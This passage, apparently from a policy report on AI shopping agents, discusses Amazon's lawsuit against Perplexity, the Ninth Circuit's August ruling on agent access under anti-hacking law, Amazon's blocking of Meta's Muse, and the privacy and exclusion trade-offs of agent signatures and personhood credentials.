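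Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and a district court granted an injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Perplexity's assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. All communication with Amazon goes through the customer's computer, so the court held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

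The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction under anti-hacking laws and left open claims for breach of contract. The court also said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose company's servers contact the website directly. It rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

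Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was about the route the instructions take, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on that route. The suit still appears to be pending.

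Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, in September, objecting that it doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse securely stores whatever users share and cannot see their passwords. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, so it might have blocked Muse even if Muse had identified itself. If shops use signatures mainly to block agents, operators will have little reason to sign, and the shops will have to rely on behavioural detectors again.

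### Privacy and the people left out

People who use agents may not want every website to know it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief supporting Perplexity (*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026), as did a group that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

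Meunier and Major warn that a signing key tied to one person would let websites track that person, so they recommend keys that represent a company or a role. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible. Delegation credentials instead name the user. A reasonable compromise is for the agent's operator to keep the user's name and reveal it only in a dispute, though the user then has to trust the operator.

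Another concern is who decides which agents count as legitimate. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signing requests but objects that Cloudflare's version lets the company decide. One reply is that any website can check a signature without Cloudflare, and that Cloudflare's proposed registry of agents would be a simple list that anyone could write. But a small agent developer would still need to get on the lists that large websites use.

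Personhood credentials could shut out far more people. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many others may refuse an iris scan. Adler and colleagues want several issuers with different methods, so that nobody depends on a single one. But each issuer can enforce its limit only on its own credentials, so with five issuers one person could hold five accounts. That still seems worthwhile for most websites, since five is far below Moltbook's average of 88 agents per human account.

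Supporters' argument that the credentials would be voluntary is less convincing if websites give people without them endless puzzles, or if an event such as Titled Tuesday makes monitoring a condition of entry. A titled player who objects to Proctor can't compete for those prizes, even if they play honestly.
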